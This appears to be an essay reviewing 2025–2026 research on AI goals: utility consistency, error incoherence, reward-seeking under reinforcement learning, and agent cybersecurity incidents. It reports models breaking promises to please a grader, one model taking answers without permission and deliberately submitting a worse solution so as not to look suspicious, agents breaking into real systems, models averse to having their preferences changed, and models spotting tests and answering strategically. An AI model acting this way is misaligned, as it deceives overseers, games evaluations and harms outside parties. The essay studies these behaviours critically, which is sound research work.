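A model could give nasty answers without having anything as organised as a set of goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders, sampled the answers repeatedly, and fitted a utility function to the results:

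chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 2 and y has an average utility of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities fits the answers well, the preferences are not consistent.

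As models got larger, the fit improved and circular preferences became rarer. Comparing three outcomes in pairs gives eight possible sets of choices, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would show circular preferences 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

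More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. The same pattern would appear if intelligence drew every agent towards the same values. Separating the two explanations would require equally capable models trained on very different text.

GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. These are bad values, but they are not alien in the sense used here, because people care about lives and wellbeing.

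Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring about the risk of hostility. But they were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about protecting one's goals. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this aversion does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

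All of these results depend on what a model picks when it may answer only "A" or "B" and nothing follows from the answer. Pooling the answers from both orderings of the options also hides some confusion, because a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent between the two, even though its answers depended only on the order.

### Erratic mistakes

A year later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They looked at what happens when a model fails, and asked whether it fails in the same way each time. They used a standard way to divide up errors:

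error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always gives 13, and another gives 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias, while a "hot mess", a model that works towards nothing in particular, would show mostly variance.

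Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question, from models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But long attempts at a question were still more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about as accurate.

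Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

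Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. A model with a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10 has an incoherence of 50%. A better model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an incoherence of 75%, although it is less erratic and its total error is 4 instead of 20.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many answers and fitted one ranking to them, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. The first study is about which outcomes a model tends to favour, and the second is about whether it reaches the same result on every attempt, so a model could have stable preferences and still perform erratically.

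The argument about catastrophe depends on how consistently an agent can pursue a goal as well as on what the goal is, because an agent that can't act steadily over a long task has little optimisation power. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts. If squared bias is 1 and variance is 4, averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to 0.25 and the incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 80% to 20%. An agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again, though it can often check a plan several times before acting.

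The study's tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training signal was not seriously wrong for any of them. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve, because other sources of error would shrink and this one would not. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about a system that comes to want something different from what training rewarded. Such a system could still answer every question correctly, in which case the study would record no error.

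### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader usually scores the model's answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

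In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model can't just imitate them. Both copies were then given a coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

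Højmark and colleagues did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
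| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the striking result is its increase in honesty once it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership did not. On a second test, which involved falsifying reports, the gap was also larger in the late version.

To check whether the late version was just more suggestible, the researchers set different authorities against each other on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, changed comparatively little. Training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

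They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Cheating is different from reward-seeking, however. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. Without the grader, the model would no longer have that reason to behave well.

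The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one family of models, and Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, is the only attempt to repeat the result on a fully documented open model. It compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after this kind of training and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo was trained differently, or because the method is delicate. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model favour what its grader rewards, but how often it does so is unknown.

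Reward would seem to be an alien goal if a model pursued high scores for their own sake, because a world that fully achieved that goal could consist of nothing but high scores and be of little use to people. But a model might seek reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding correction, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had studied o3's reasoning wrote that colleagues often thought o3 wanted only a high score on its current task, but that the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is".

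### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

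A simplified example shows why. Suppose each round of training strengthens whatever earned the reward. A trick that works in only one environment gains one point per round there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards gains half a point per round in any environment. After 10,000 rounds in a single environment, the trick has 10,000 points and the habit has 5,000. If developers instead spread those rounds evenly over 100 environments, each environment's trick has only 100 points, while the habit still has 5,000.

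This is a different reason from Bostrom's or Land's to expect models to converge on a common aim. The aim would spread because training rewards it in so many settings, whether or not it would help the model achieve anything else.

The habit of trying to do what the user wants also works almost everywhere. In the example, it would gain as much as reward-seeking in every round where the grader rewarded what the user wanted. If the grader got this wrong in 2% of rounds, helpfulness would finish with 4,900 points and reward-seeking with 5,000. Reward-seeking's advantage over real helpfulness therefore comes mainly from faults in the grader rather than from variety, and a small advantage could grow if training went on long enough.

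The starting point matters too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, in which the pace of a behaviour's spread is proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

where g is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternative, and π is how common it already is. A behaviour found in half of a model's attempts spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them, for the same advantage. With one constant taken from a single run, a related equation for the reward itself predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The developers then used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, such as needless formatting.

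A model that has learned ordinary helpfulness from human writing starts out often helpful and rarely reward-seeking, which should slow the growth of reward-seeking. But *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it is at first. A toy model is limited evidence, but this one suggests that good starting values might only delay the problem.

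Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies similar reasoning to schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal, which in training it always does. Because this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it might disappear, leaving a model that simply wants whatever training favours. This counts against the idea that most goals compatible with good behaviour in training are about equally likely to result from it. But the argument is not very reassuring, because Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that such a model might later acquire a more ambitious goal. This might need to happen only once if copies of the model share memory and can pass the goal on.

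### Human characters under further training

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current models seem much less alien than the paperclip maximiser because they learned by imitating people. A system that becomes intelligent this way, they argue, should pick up roughly human goals along with human reasoning. But developers now also train models to get correct answers to problems that a program can check. This resembles the training of the board-game programs whose moves looked strange to experts, and Salib and Goldstein expect that human-like goals may drift under it.

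In 2026 Anthropic proposed the Persona Selection Model, an account of what language models imitate. On this account, a model that learns to predict human writing must learn to portray many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* builds on this idea by treating a model's motivations as the features it uses to portray a character, and suggests that training can strengthen these features along with the answers they produce. That would explain Betley's result, because rewarding a model for planting flaws would also strengthen the sort of character who plants them. It would also explain why the harmless version of the experiment had no such effect, since a teacher who shows a class insecure code is not acting maliciously.

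Anthropic tries to shape this character directly. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its general-access models. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, instead of listing rules. When aims conflict, Claude should put safety first, which mainly means not undermining human oversight. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* says that the company's 2023 constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves. The same is true of the new one, so finding out how the models behave requires studying them directly.

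Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, suggest that the character does not entirely displace reward-seeking. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account when neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning increased as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

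A model can think about its grader and still be decent, just as a conscientious student can think about the exam. These observations also come from training, where there is a grader. But they are hard to reconcile with the hope that values learned from human writing will survive whatever further training developers do. A better test of the constitution would be to train one of two copies of a model on it, put both copies through the same reinforcement learning, and then repeat Højmark's experiment on each.

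A model's cheating can resemble a person's. Højmark and colleagues mention a case in which Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Human writing contains a great deal about how to avoid getting caught, which is a reason to doubt Heylighen's expectation that learning from it would filter out plans a decent author would not suggest.

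### Agents that broke into real systems

Serious incidents also occurred outside the laboratory in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

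Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September, after Claude models broke into real systems in four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

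Neither motive seems alien. Exam candidates often want to know how marks are awarded, and many people have ignored a warning because they wanted to finish a job. The agents were doing what someone had asked, or something closely connected with it, while giving too little weight to everyone else, and they didn't need a long-term plan to do this.

That lack of weight is still a defect in what the agents cared about, and may be a dangerous one. In Carlsmith's terms, they were not averse enough to the act itself. They did not have to want anything strange for their aims to conflict with other people's interests. An ordinary goal can become alien if the agent weighs nothing else against it. Winning a security exercise is a reasonable goal, but a world rearranged entirely to win one would contain little else that people value. Thorstad counts such neglect of harm among the kinds of misalignment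 that could be serious enough for catastrophe.

The Claude incidents also illustrate Taylor's point about trading beliefs for utilities. An agent that thinks there is a 10% chance that its target is real and gives the harm a weight of 10 will behave like one that thinks there is a 50% chance and gives the harm a weight of 2, because the expected harm is 1 in both cases. Better evidence could correct the first agent, which has misjudged its situation, but would do much less to stop the second, which cares too little. Anthropic's view that the models discounted the evidence lies somewhere between these two cases, since an agent may be slow to believe whatever would force it to stop work.

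Like OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the incidents suggest that a system can overstep its instructions without a drive to survive. They also limit how reassuring incoherence can be, because hundreds of agents took part in the same attack, whatever their individual errors were like.

### From these models to a superintelligence

All of these systems are far less capable than the agent in the argument for catastrophe, and developers may build that agent by other methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, says he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those that an average person would, he would probably choose Claude's. But he remains very worried about future models. These views are consistent if new abilities and new kinds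 of training could change a model's motives.

Apollo Research, which carried out the grader experiments with OpenAI, says in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". So it now gives priority to studying how models' motives change as they are trained further and become more aware of their situation. This is sensible, because a pattern that has held across many models is a better basis for prediction than a test of one. But Højmark's main result rests on only four saved versions of o3, and a trend can stop or reverse.

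More capable models may also be harder to test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected this to be the right answer. The researchers therefore planted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the question. They doubt this will keep working, since a future model might realise that someone had altered its beliefs.

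These experiments also did not use what Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. It is therefore equally hard to confirm by experiment Carlsmith's hope that an AI with strange motives could still refuse to take over and Yudkowsky's fear that it would not refuse.

The results are more useful for refuting claims that something cannot happen than for supporting predictions about all future systems. One clear example is enough to show that a capable model can lose its good values after a little training, or that a model trained on human writing can learn to do what its grader rewards against its developers' wishes. Showing that every future system will do so, or that none will, takes far more evidence.
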